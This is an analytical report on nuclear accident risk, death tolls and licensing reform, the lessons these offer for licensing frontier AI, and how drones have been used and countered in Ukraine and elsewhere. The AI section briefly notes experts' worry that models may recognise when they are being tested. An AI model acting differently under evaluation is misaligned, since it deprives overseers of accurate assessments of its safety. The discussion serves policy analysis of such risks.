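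According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), studies from the mid-1990s implied a 10 per cent chance per decade of a core-damage accident somewhere in a fleet of 100 American reactors, while more recent studies implied about 5 per cent. Changes to the plants and better modelling both contributed to the fall.

### Do the numbers match the record?

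The expected number of accidents is

reactor-years × core damage frequency

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. A common regulatory benchmark is one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, which would mean about two accidents so far. The actual number depends on what counts as an accident. Siu and colleagues list several published counts made soon after the Fukushima accident of 2011. No power reactor has suffered core damage since then, so the table divides three of those counts by 20,000 reactor-years.

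| What counts as an accident | Number | Implied frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately, plus Fermi 1 in Michigan | 6 | 1 in 3,300 |
| All of these, plus five lesser or disputed cases, some at early or experimental reactors | 11 | 1 in 1,800 |

If accidents happened independently at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more by now would be about 32 per cent, so the shortest list is compatible with the benchmark. The chance of six or more would be under 2 per cent, but that figure overstates the evidence against the models, because one tsunami caused three of the six accidents and so they were not independent.

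American risk assessments give a lower average frequency, about one core-damage accident in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents worldwide would be about 8 per cent. But the NRC objects to using world totals to judge American plants, because reactors differ greatly and owners improve them after each accident. In the United States, Siu and colleagues count one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years at ordinary commercial reactors. The assessed average implies a 17 per cent chance of at least one accident in that many reactor-years, so the American record does little to confirm or refute the assessments.

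The NRC's objection is reasonable, but a regulator could make it after any accident. Critics think there is a more basic problem. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites research that found such models had "dramatically" underestimated the risk. It also cites the French company Areva's estimate of one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for a newer design. Nobody can check that figure against experience, because supporting it at the usual 95 per cent confidence would take almost 5 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 11,000 years for a fleet the size of today's.

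Engineers estimate the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves from long operating records, and these estimates have held up well. Risk assessments are more likely to go wrong by leaving something out. The Reactor Safety Study treated fire only briefly, and detailed fire models came after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. A French study later showed that a reactor could be about as dangerous while shut down as at full power, a risk that earlier assessments had mostly ignored. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the published ranges of uncertainty usually don't account for such omissions. Risk assessments therefore seem more trustworthy for comparing designs than for predicting the number of accidents.

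### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but the containment building held almost all the radioactive material. The amount of radioactive iodine that escaped was less than a millionth of Chernobyl's, and nobody has shown that the accident killed anyone. A similar valve had stuck at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but a warning about it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demanded better control rooms, more training on simulators and stronger emergency planning.

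The Chernobyl accident, on 26 April 1986 in Soviet Ukraine, began during a safety test for which the operators had disabled protective systems. The reactor's power rose when its cooling water boiled, and inserting the control rods briefly raised it further. The reactor exploded, and because it had no full containment building, the fire spread radioactive material across Europe. Soviet engineers later modified other reactors of the same type, and governments agreed to warn one another quickly of accidents.

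On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose owner, TEPCO, had prepared for less than 6 metres. The water flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors overheated and melted. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not built defences against one. Japan's nuclear safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012, when the government replaced the regulator with an independent agency. In the United States, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for the loss of all normal power and cooling, and the plants' owners bought portable pumps and generators.

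Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provide some of the best evidence that safety rules matter. Both cores suffered severe damage, but only Three Mile Island's was inside a strong containment building. Fukushima shows that a licence can be out of date, since the plant was licensed to operate even though its regulator had not made TEPCO act on the new tsunami estimate.

### How many people died

Thirty people died from the Chernobyl explosion or from acute radiation sickness soon afterwards. Estimates of later deaths vary. *Nuclear Essentials*, from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives 46 deaths so far, while WISE International's *The Chernobyl death toll* cites estimates as high as 93,000.

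The high estimates use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, however small. If a million people each receive 10 millisieverts, about the dose from a CT scan, a typical risk factor of 5 per cent per sievert gives

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 500 deaths

Perhaps 200,000 of the same million people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra 500. Counting more countries where doses were tiny also raises the total, which explains much of the range.

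The best-known estimate of deaths from the Chernobyl accident is 4,000. The Hong Kong Observatory's *How many people died and how many more are likely to die* explains that this figure adds 3,940 predicted cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people to the deaths of about 50 emergency workers and 9 children. Scientific American traces it to a 2005 United Nations press release that presented the number as new, although it came from a 1996 paper. The paper's lead author, Elisabeth Cardis, said it "was never meant to make the headlines" ten years later.

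Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* reports that the UN's scientific committee on radiation was more optimistic in 2008, concluding that the public's exposure had been low and that it did not expect harm to their health. Some scientists doubt that very small doses do any damage, but such doses could still cause too few deaths to detect, so the count of known deaths is best treated as a minimum.

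The dispute over Fukushima's death toll is mainly about whether to count deaths from the evacuation. Gapminder's *Fear of nuclear* cites 61 very old and ill people who died during the hasty evacuation and about 1,600 later deaths among evacuees. The World Nuclear Association says the accident caused no casualties. That can be true only if the evacuation deaths are excluded, but the accident caused the evacuation, even if a slower, better-planned one would have saved many of those people.

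Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Dividing the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours (TWh) of nuclear electricity generated worldwide from 1965 to 2021 gives 0.03 deaths per TWh. The figures for coal and gas, about 25 and 3 deaths per TWh, come from a 2007 study of European power stations and are mostly deaths from air pollution. In the table, the Fukushima figure stays the same and only the Chernobyl figure changes.

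| Deaths assumed at Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 |
| 93,000 | 0.98 |

Even the highest estimate puts nuclear power's death rate well below that of gas and far below that of coal. Our World in Data also thinks the true rates for fossil fuels could be four to nine times higher, because many power stations outside Europe are dirtier and closer to cities. Deaths from air pollution are also statistical estimates, so the World Nuclear Association is inconsistent in comparing them only with confirmed radiation deaths.

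These rates show that nuclear power has been much safer than coal, but they don't show that licensing is the reason. A reactor needs very little fuel and produces no smoke, so it would probably compare well with coal even under fairly poor regulation.

### Peer review and capped liability

In 1979, after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they realised that a bad accident at one plant could close all the others. INPO teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years, watch the staff at work and grade the plant. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives see them and they can affect insurance costs. INPO also circulates reports of faults and near misses. Such reports might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. Operators set up a similar worldwide association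 in 1989, after Chernobyl.

Peer review works well partly because an operator that ignores its peers may soon have to deal with the NRC, which can shut its plant down. Most American utilities also had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by helping one another.

From the start, insurers would not cover the full cost of a possible disaster, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what the industry would have to pay. Today an operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large American reactor contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would decide how to pay for anything beyond that. In a serious accident, victims do not have to prove that the operator was negligent.

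The pool gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. But the cap on liability is a subsidy, because the public bears the largest risks. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion), including compensation and cleanup. Removing the cap would not fully solve this. Japanese law set no cap on the liability of TEPCO, the plant's operator, and the state still had to rescue the company because it could not pay.

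### Why reactors became so expensive

American reactors became much more expensive from the late 1960s. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that those finished after the Three Mile Island accident typically cost nearly three times as much as earlier ones, after adjusting for inflation. Some owners had to rebuild parts of half-finished plants to meet new rules. In South Korea, costs fell while companies repeatedly built similar reactors. Critics replied that the study left out interest payments, which grow quickly when a project is late, and relied on unaudited Korean industry figures.

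*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the increase in construction costs by component. Indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

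These findings support the view that economics and management mattered more than regulation, but they don't fully separate the causes. A supervisor may be on site because the rules require extra checks, and a crew may be idle because it is waiting for an approval. Other causes clearly had little to do with the NRC. Utilities were already cancelling orders before 1979, as interest rates rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened about seven years late at more than twice the original budget, partly because the builders started before finishing the detailed design.

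If regulation did keep reactors from being built, pollution from the coal and gas plants that utilities used instead killed some people. A large reactor generates about 8 TWh a year. At Our World in Data's death rates, generating the same electricity from coal would kill nearly 200 people a year, and from gas just over 20. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by 2009. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

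Germany closed its reactors by a political decision, so those deaths are little evidence of what licensing does. Nobody knows how many more reactors American utilities would have built under lighter safety rules, so nobody can work out how many people the rules killed indirectly. Coal is so deadly that the rules could easily have killed more people than they saved from accidents. But lighter rules might also have led to another serious accident and a public demand to close the industry down.

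### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says the new rules should weigh safety concerns against the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security, and should set an 18-month deadline for deciding on licences to build and operate a reactor. The order also required the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which underlies many radiation limits.

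The NRC has since adopted Part 53, its first new framework for licensing reactors in decades, which gives designers more freedom to justify their choices with risk analysis. NEI Magazine reports that officials expect it to cut the cost of an application by as much as half. In July 2026 the agency proposed a larger, 553-page overhaul (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC). By early September the agency had proposed nearly all the rules the order called for, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

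Two later changes affect who checks a design. A final rule issued in October makes it easier for companies to rely on the Department of Energy's or the Department of War's earlier approvals of demonstration reactors (NRC). Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's chairman supported the change.

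An analyst quoted by Politico Pro (2026) welcomed the new rules because they would give companies more certainty about approvals. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warns that faster licensing must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independent oversight. Trump's dismissal of one of the agency's commissioners in June 2025 gives some reason to worry about this. The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, so giving its approvals more weight partly reverses the separation between promotion and regulation that Congress made in 1974, although the NRC still issues the commercial licence.

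If the advisory committee concentrates on novelty in its narrower role, it could miss a case like Fukushima, where reactors of an old design faced a hazard that TEPCO already knew about. That risk depends largely on how broadly the NRC interprets "safety-significant". The savings may also disappoint supporters, because a cheaper application does not make construction crews more productive.

### What AI regulators could borrow

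Proposals to license the most advanced AI models became common in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes two kinds of licence, one for releasing a model widely and one for developing it. Release licences would be closer to those in other dangerous industries, but they might come too late for a model that could do great harm, so a developer might also have to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before training a new one. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND research institute, told the US Senate that they supported licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first be required to notify the government of large training runs, then to assess the risks, and perhaps later to get approval.

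American states have so far chosen to require disclosure from AI developers. California's SB 53 makes developers publish assessments of catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). New York's RAISE Act makes large developers disclose their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law makes a company prove that its model is safe before training it.

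*Taking control* (2023) would require such proof for any model above a compute threshold. It cites as a precedent an NRC limit of 0.1 per cent on added cancer risk, but overstates how strict the limit is. The NRC's goal is that living near a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a person's existing risk of dying of cancer, an increase of about 2 in a million a year. The agency uses this goal to guide its rules and does not require each applicant to prove that they meet it. *Taking control* also concedes that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety".

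That is the main obstacle. Reactor engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail and look up how often its parts break. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system, which people use in endless different ways and whose reasoning its own developers don't fully understand. Test scores measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. Touzet and colleagues describe one proposed formula:

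P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(misuse causes harm)

If experts knew each factor only to within ten times either way, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that it may be impossible to make a conclusive safety case for a very advanced model before training it. Even if an estimate were reliable, there would be no official limit to compare it with, because no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026).

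Supporters of licensing can reply that nuclear regulation also began without these numbers. The United States had about fifty power reactors by the time the Reactor Safety Study appeared. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people but could not estimate how likely one was. Regulators relied on pass-or-fail tests, strong buildings and distance from cities. AI regulators could likewise begin with requirements they can already check, such as protecting model weights from theft, allowing outside testing and having a reliable way to shut a system down.

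This is a good argument for not waiting, but early nuclear regulators understood the physics well enough to calculate how much heat and pressure a containment building had to withstand. Touzet and colleagues recommend fixed requirements for the worst AI risks too, but acknowledge that strong guarantees are difficult because current models are opaque. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop also worried that models may recognise when they are being tested. An AI licence would therefore provide less assurance of safety than a reactor licence does, at least for now.

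Incident reporting seems easier to copy, because a company can describe what went wrong without calculating how often it will happen. Hatz cites a proposal that developers decide in advance which events they must report, to avoid arguing about it during a crisis. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), argues that AI companies are hostages of one another, much as nuclear operators were, and could learn from how that industry regulated itself. But AI companies compete far more directly than utilities did, and a frank report might help a rival or a plaintiff. A body like INPO would probably need backing from a regulator and some protection for what companies tell it.

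A cap on liability would be harder to justify for AI. Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents because companies would not build reactors otherwise, whereas AI companies are already building their systems. But unlimited liability would do little to deter a company from taking risks that could cost more than it owns. The shared insurance pool may be the more useful part of Price-Anderson, because a similar pool for AI would make each company help pay for its rivals' accidents and so give it a reason to care how they behave.

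## How societies have dealt with drones after they spread

Shops were selling small drones to anyone before most countries had written rules for them. Governments therefore had no chance to refuse permission first, as nuclear regulators can when a company wants to build a reactor. Export controls on military drones hardly affected small drones either, so armies, police forces and airports have had to cope with drones that other people already own.

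### The scale of drone use in Ukraine

Ukraine made roughly 2 million drones in 2024. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said it was making 10 million a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The defence ministry's procurement agency also received almost 3.7 times as many drones as a year earlier (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). That is a rise of about 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the article's title, and it measures deliveries to one agency rather than total production.

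Russia attacks cities and power stations with large numbers of long-range drones. In mid-October it launched 850 Shahed-type drones in about a day, according to Zelensky, during attacks that killed at least 17 people (Heins, 2026, *Russian attacks kill at least 17, injure 67 across Ukraine*). Zelensky also says Ukrainian intelligence has obtained Russian plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

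The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (2026) reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between 1 January and 25 October, or about 1,000 a day. Units film each hit, and a government technology agency checks the videos. This is better evidence than most wartime claims, but it comes from one side. A video may not show whether a soldier was wounded, and units have a reason to overclaim because confirmed hits earn them points they can exchange for equipment. If Ukraine made drones at a rate of 10 million a year throughout that period, it made about 27 for every casualty, though many of those drones only watch the enemy or attack other drones.

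The share of all casualties that drones cause is less certain. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in September that drones carried out 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but this is not a share of casualties, because a strike may hit nobody or several people. Early in 2025 a member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee put drones' share of casualties on both sides at about 70 per cent.

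United Nations monitors in Ukraine verify civilian casualties one by one, so their figures are minimums. Short-range drones killed 226 civilians in 2024 and 577 in 2025. In October 2026 they killed 68 and injured 380, which was 19 per cent of all civilian casualties that month, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Long-range weapons caused another 55 per cent, but the UN counts drones and missiles together in that category, so drones' total share could be from 19 to 74 per cent.

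Civilian casualties in Ukraine from all weapons were 63 per cent higher in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier, and deaths rose by 39 per cent, to 2,957. Drones were only part of the reason. On 2 November bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha where people were collecting aid, killing 72, according to Ukrainian authorities (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026, *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks*). That is more civilians than short-range drones killed in all of October. The UN has counted almost 18,000 civilians killed in the war since February 2022 (Global Issues, 2026, *Ukraine*).

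### Jammers, cables, nets and interceptors

In 2022 the Russian and Ukrainian armies flew mostly commercial quadcopters, using them to look for targets and drop grenades. First-person-view (FPV) drones became common the following year. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and flies the drone and its explosive into the target.

Jamming was the first widespread defence. A radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the video back, and a jammer drowns out the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. In May 2023 researchers at RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with jamming a major cause. Pilots moved to frequencies that the jammers did not cover, and the other side then built jammers for those. A change of frequency might help for a few weeks or months, but jamming still stops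 many radio-controlled drones.

Russian units got round jamming in 2024 with fibre-optic drones. The cable unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies, so there is no radio link to jam and no signal to give away the pilot's position. But the spool is heavy, and the cable can snag or break. Early models flew about 10 km and later ones 20 km or more. Russia used the drones against the main supply road into the part of its Kursk region that Ukraine had captured, and Ukrainian troops withdrew from most of that area in March 2025. Ukraine built its own fibre-optic drones in large numbers that year, so Russia's lead lasted about a year. Each side can now stop the other's fibre-optic drones only by physical means, such as shooting them down or cutting the cable.

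Nets are a simple defense against drones. Soldiers and local authorities hang them over supply roads, streets and guns, and French fishermen have donated old ones. The mesh catches the propellers or sets off the explosive before the drone reaches a vehicle. Pilots look for gaps or use one drone to tear a hole for the next. Nets have given both sides useful protection for years, but only where crews keep mending them.

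A long-range Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot missile several million, so Ukraine could not afford to shoot down thousands of Shaheds with missiles. Instead, it developed small, fast interceptor drones that chase and hit them. Powers cites a Ukrainian foundation that buys the interceptors for less than $2,000 each.

*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) compares the number of long-range drones Russia launched each week with the number Ukraine shot down. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March. In one week in May Russia launched 2,500 drones, but Ukraine stopped a large share, and Russian launches then fell noticeably. Russia brought in jet-powered drones, which are harder to catch, and launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. The share that Ukraine intercepted began to fall, only a few months after its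 interceptors had started working at scale. By late October Ukraine had designed new interceptors for the jet-powered drones but still had to mass-produce them, while attacks by ordinary Shaheds were increasing again.

Engineers have also made drones more autonomous, mainly to cope with jamming. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres even if the radio link fails. This works better against a vehicle in the open than against a soldier under trees, and decoys can fool it. Neither side seems to have gained a lasting advantage from it. A person still chooses the target in most attacks.

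Armies have changed how they fight in response to drones. Vehicles that move in daylight within several kilometres of the front are likely to attract a drone, so soldiers walk, spread out and hide. According to *Glide bomb then infiltrate. This is Russia's new way of war* (Axe, 2026), Russia now relies on glide bombs and infantry who slip between Ukrainian positions, rather than on artillery and tanks.

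These adaptations have probably saved many lives, but casualties have not fallen. According to the Ukrainian ministry, drones killed or wounded 29,572 Russians in January and 32,739 in September, and the monthly number stayed between about 26,000 and 34,000 all year. Ukraine was receiving far more drones than in 2025, so each one may have been less effective.

### Armed groups

Cheap drones have also let armed groups attack from the air. Yemen's Houthis have used them against ships and Saudi oil facilities, and one of their drones killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024. An Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone in January 2024. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, repeatedly bombed Port Sudan with drones in May 2025. Mexican drug cartels use drones to drop explosives on rivals and villages.

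War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes resistance fighters in Myanmar who use 3D printers and Chinese civilian drones to make aircraft that carry mortar bombs. It also mentions early reports that Ukrainian operators and 150 drones helped the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrow Bashar al-Assad in 2024. Assad's army had lost much of its outside support by then, so it is hard to say how much the drones contributed.

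Most of these groups control territory, have a state sponsor or are fighting a civil war. Drone parts are easy to buy, but individual terrorists in countries at peace have rarely killed anyone with a drone, probably in large part because a gun or a car takes less skill to use.

### Rules for civilian drones

The United States began requiring owners to register drones heavier than 250 grams in December 2015. A court struck the rule down for hobbyists in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. Since 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also enforced remote identification, under which a drone broadcasts its serial number, its position and the position of the pilot or take-off point. The European Union has similar requirements, and Britain began phasing in its own in January 2026. Most countries also require permission to fly near airports or above about 120 metres.

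Remote identification rules help with careless pilots more than hostile ones, who can switch off the broadcast or build a drone without it. The rules also work only if someone monitors the broadcasts, and in 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that many police forces knew little about remote identification or how to use it.

Manufacturers can build no-fly zones into their drones' software. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, did this for years, but in January 2025 it replaced most automatic blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. A few days earlier, a small DJI drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The plane landed safely but could not fly again for several days.

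Drones have disrupted airports more since 2025. Drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for nearly four hours on 22 September 2025. Munich's airport closed on two successive nights in early October, affecting more than 9,000 passengers, and Brussels's closed in November. Germany's air traffic control agency counted 172 disruptions from drones in the first nine months of 2025, up from 129 in the same months of 2024. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near American airports each month.

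Many reported drone sightings are mistaken. During a scare in New Jersey in late 2024, the FBI received about 5,000 tips and found only about 100 worth pursuing. Many people had seen ordinary aircraft or stars. Even a false alarm disrupts flights if it closes an airport. No airliner is known to have crashed after hitting a civilian drone, partly because most of these drones are light and airports stop flights when drones are reported.

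A real intruder is difficult to stop near a city, because jamming can disrupt other equipment and a falling drone can hurt someone. American law also allowed only a few federal departments to bring a drone down until December 2025, when Congress extended the power to trained state and local police. Germany's cabinet approved a similar power for its federal police in October 2025. Military incursions are even harder to stop. When about 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO fighter jets shot down only a few of them.

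The United States has restricted Chinese drones because officials worry that the drones could send data to China and that the United States depends on a rival for an important product. In 2023, Congress barred federal agencies from buying them. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign-made models, with some later exemptions, but owners could keep flying the drones they had. These limits may help American manufacturers, but they do little to prevent accidents or attacks, since American-made drones can also be flown into airports.

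### American rules on drone strikes

The United States has used armed drones to kill suspected terrorists in countries where it was not openly at war, starting in Yemen in 2002. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, counted 57 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under President George W. Bush and 563 under Barack Obama, most of them by drones.

In 2013 Barack Obama required "near certainty" that a strike outside a war zone would not kill or injure civilians, and required that the target pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Donald Trump dropped the threat requirement in 2017 and let commanders approve more strikes themselves. Joe Biden restored most of the restrictions in 2022, and the second Trump administration loosened them again early in 2025, according to press reports. In September 2025 American forces began using drones and other aircraft to attack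 boats that they said were carrying drugs, and by the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people. Many lawyers consider these killings illegal because the crews were criminal suspects, not enemy soldiers.

The number of civilian deaths is disputed. In 2016 the government said that 473 strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau's range for the same period was 380 to 801, six to seven times as high. Officials said they had secret intelligence about who the dead were. The Bureau relied on news reports, witnesses and leaked documents, some of which may have been wrong. But the government has also made serious mistakes with its own information. After a drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting the error.

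Restraint seems to have saved lives. The Bureau recorded at least 89 civilian deaths from 128 strikes in Pakistan in 2010, and at most four from 27 strikes in 2013. Much of that fall came before Obama issued the guidance, so the written rule may have confirmed a change already under way. Each president could also easily rewrite the rule without asking Congress. In 2019 Trump ended the requirement to publish a yearly count that included CIA strikes, which made any later change in civilian deaths harder to see.

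### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have been discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the head of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026.

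On 21 November 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on "killer robots". Conference president Julien Thoni said some governments had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most members wanted binding rules, but decisions need consensus. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The wording leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down".

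Thoni expects the work to sort out which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation. Even a strong text would not cover most drones now in use in Ukraine, because a pilot picks their targets. Drones that steer themselves for the last few hundred metres are a borderline case. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because the same drone can wait for a person's approval or act without it, depending on its software.

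The majority could write a treaty without the objectors, as governments did for landmines in 1997. The largest military powers stayed out of that treaty, and since 2025 five members that border Russia have decided to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same problem, since the countries most likely to use them would have the most reason to refuse to join.

Even without a new treaty, the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians with any weapon. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone pilots had hunted civilians in the Kherson region and that this amounted to a crime against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on camera. Existing law covered these attacks, so the problem was enforcement.

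### How the forecasts turned out

Scholars were debating whether drones would transform war well before 2022. In *Why concerns over drone proliferation are overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that drones would not. They said drone warfare requires satellites, command centres, trained crews and years of practice as well as the drones themselves, and that only the richest and most advanced countries would manage this. They added that even rifle fire could bring down the drones of the day.

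Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016), in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, expected existing drones to matter little in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down, but more for counterterrorism, domestic repression and armed groups. A summary of their longer article, *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, predicts that drones will rarely be "winning weapons". Horowitz and his colleagues allowed that faster, stealthier or swarming drones might change this later.

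In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues tested whether drones favour the attacker, help weak armies against strong ones or put an end to close combat. They found that drones did none of these in the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan's 2020 victory in Nagorno-Karabakh, supposedly the best example of a drone revolution, still depended on close combat. For the decisive battle, at Shusha, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and fought in the streets, while fog kept the drones away.

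| Forecast | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Gilli and Gilli: Turkey and Iran are not catching up | Wrong. Turkey became the largest exporter, and Russia mass-produces an Iranian design |
| Gilli and Gilli: wars between states fought with drones are not viable soon | Wrong by late 2020, in Nagorno-Karabakh |
| Gilli and Gilli: mortars and car bombs suit armed groups better | Wrong for many groups in civil wars, perhaps right for lone attackers |
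| Horowitz and colleagues: air defences limit existing drones in wars between states | Largely right for large drones, but cheap ones arrived in huge numbers |
| Horowitz and colleagues: drones will be useful to armed groups | Right |
| Calcara and colleagues: drones do not favour the attacker | Right so far on the ground in Ukraine, less clear for long-range attacks |
| Calcara and colleagues: drones do not help the weak against the strong | Doubtful, given Ukraine's reliance on them |
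| Calcara and colleagues: close combat will continue | Right |

The Turkish forecast was already out of date when it appeared in May 2016, since Turkey had test-fired missiles from the TB2 in December 2015. The larger error was to treat the Predator and the Reaper as the model for all drones. Calcara and colleagues say in a footnote that they examined only long-endurance drones, in a class that starts at 600 kg. They repeated the argument a few months into the Ukraine war in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (2022), and the editor added a note that experience in Ukraine and elsewhere had shown how vulnerable such drones are. The editor was right, but an army can afford to lose most of its drones if each costs a few hundred dollars.

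The sceptics were right that organisation matters. Ukraine has a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, a system that records every hit and a large industry that constantly redesigns its products. It also has artillery, Western air defences and hundreds of thousands of soldiers. So Calcara and colleagues' claim that drones alone cannot make up for a weaker army still holds, although it is narrower than the one in their paper's title.

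People still disagree about whether drones have revolutionized war. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, concluded that drones had not fundamentally changed war and would not decide who won. War Room still argued in August 2026 that drones had added new tactics without affecting strategic outcomes. The second claim seems too strong. Drones have not won the war for Ukraine, but it has been short of shells and infantry for much of the war and would probably have lost more ground without them. Drones also cause a large majority of casualties and keep vehicles off the roads, so they have changed fighting a great deal, whether or not that counts as a revolution.

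### What limited the harm

Drones have done little physical harm in countries at peace. Registration and flight limits have helped prevent accidents, but they have done much less to prevent attacks, because a terrorist would not register. Bigger reasons for the rarity of attacks are low interest among potential attackers, ordinary policing and the small load that a cheap drone can carry. Airports have limited the danger mainly by closing, which delays passengers.

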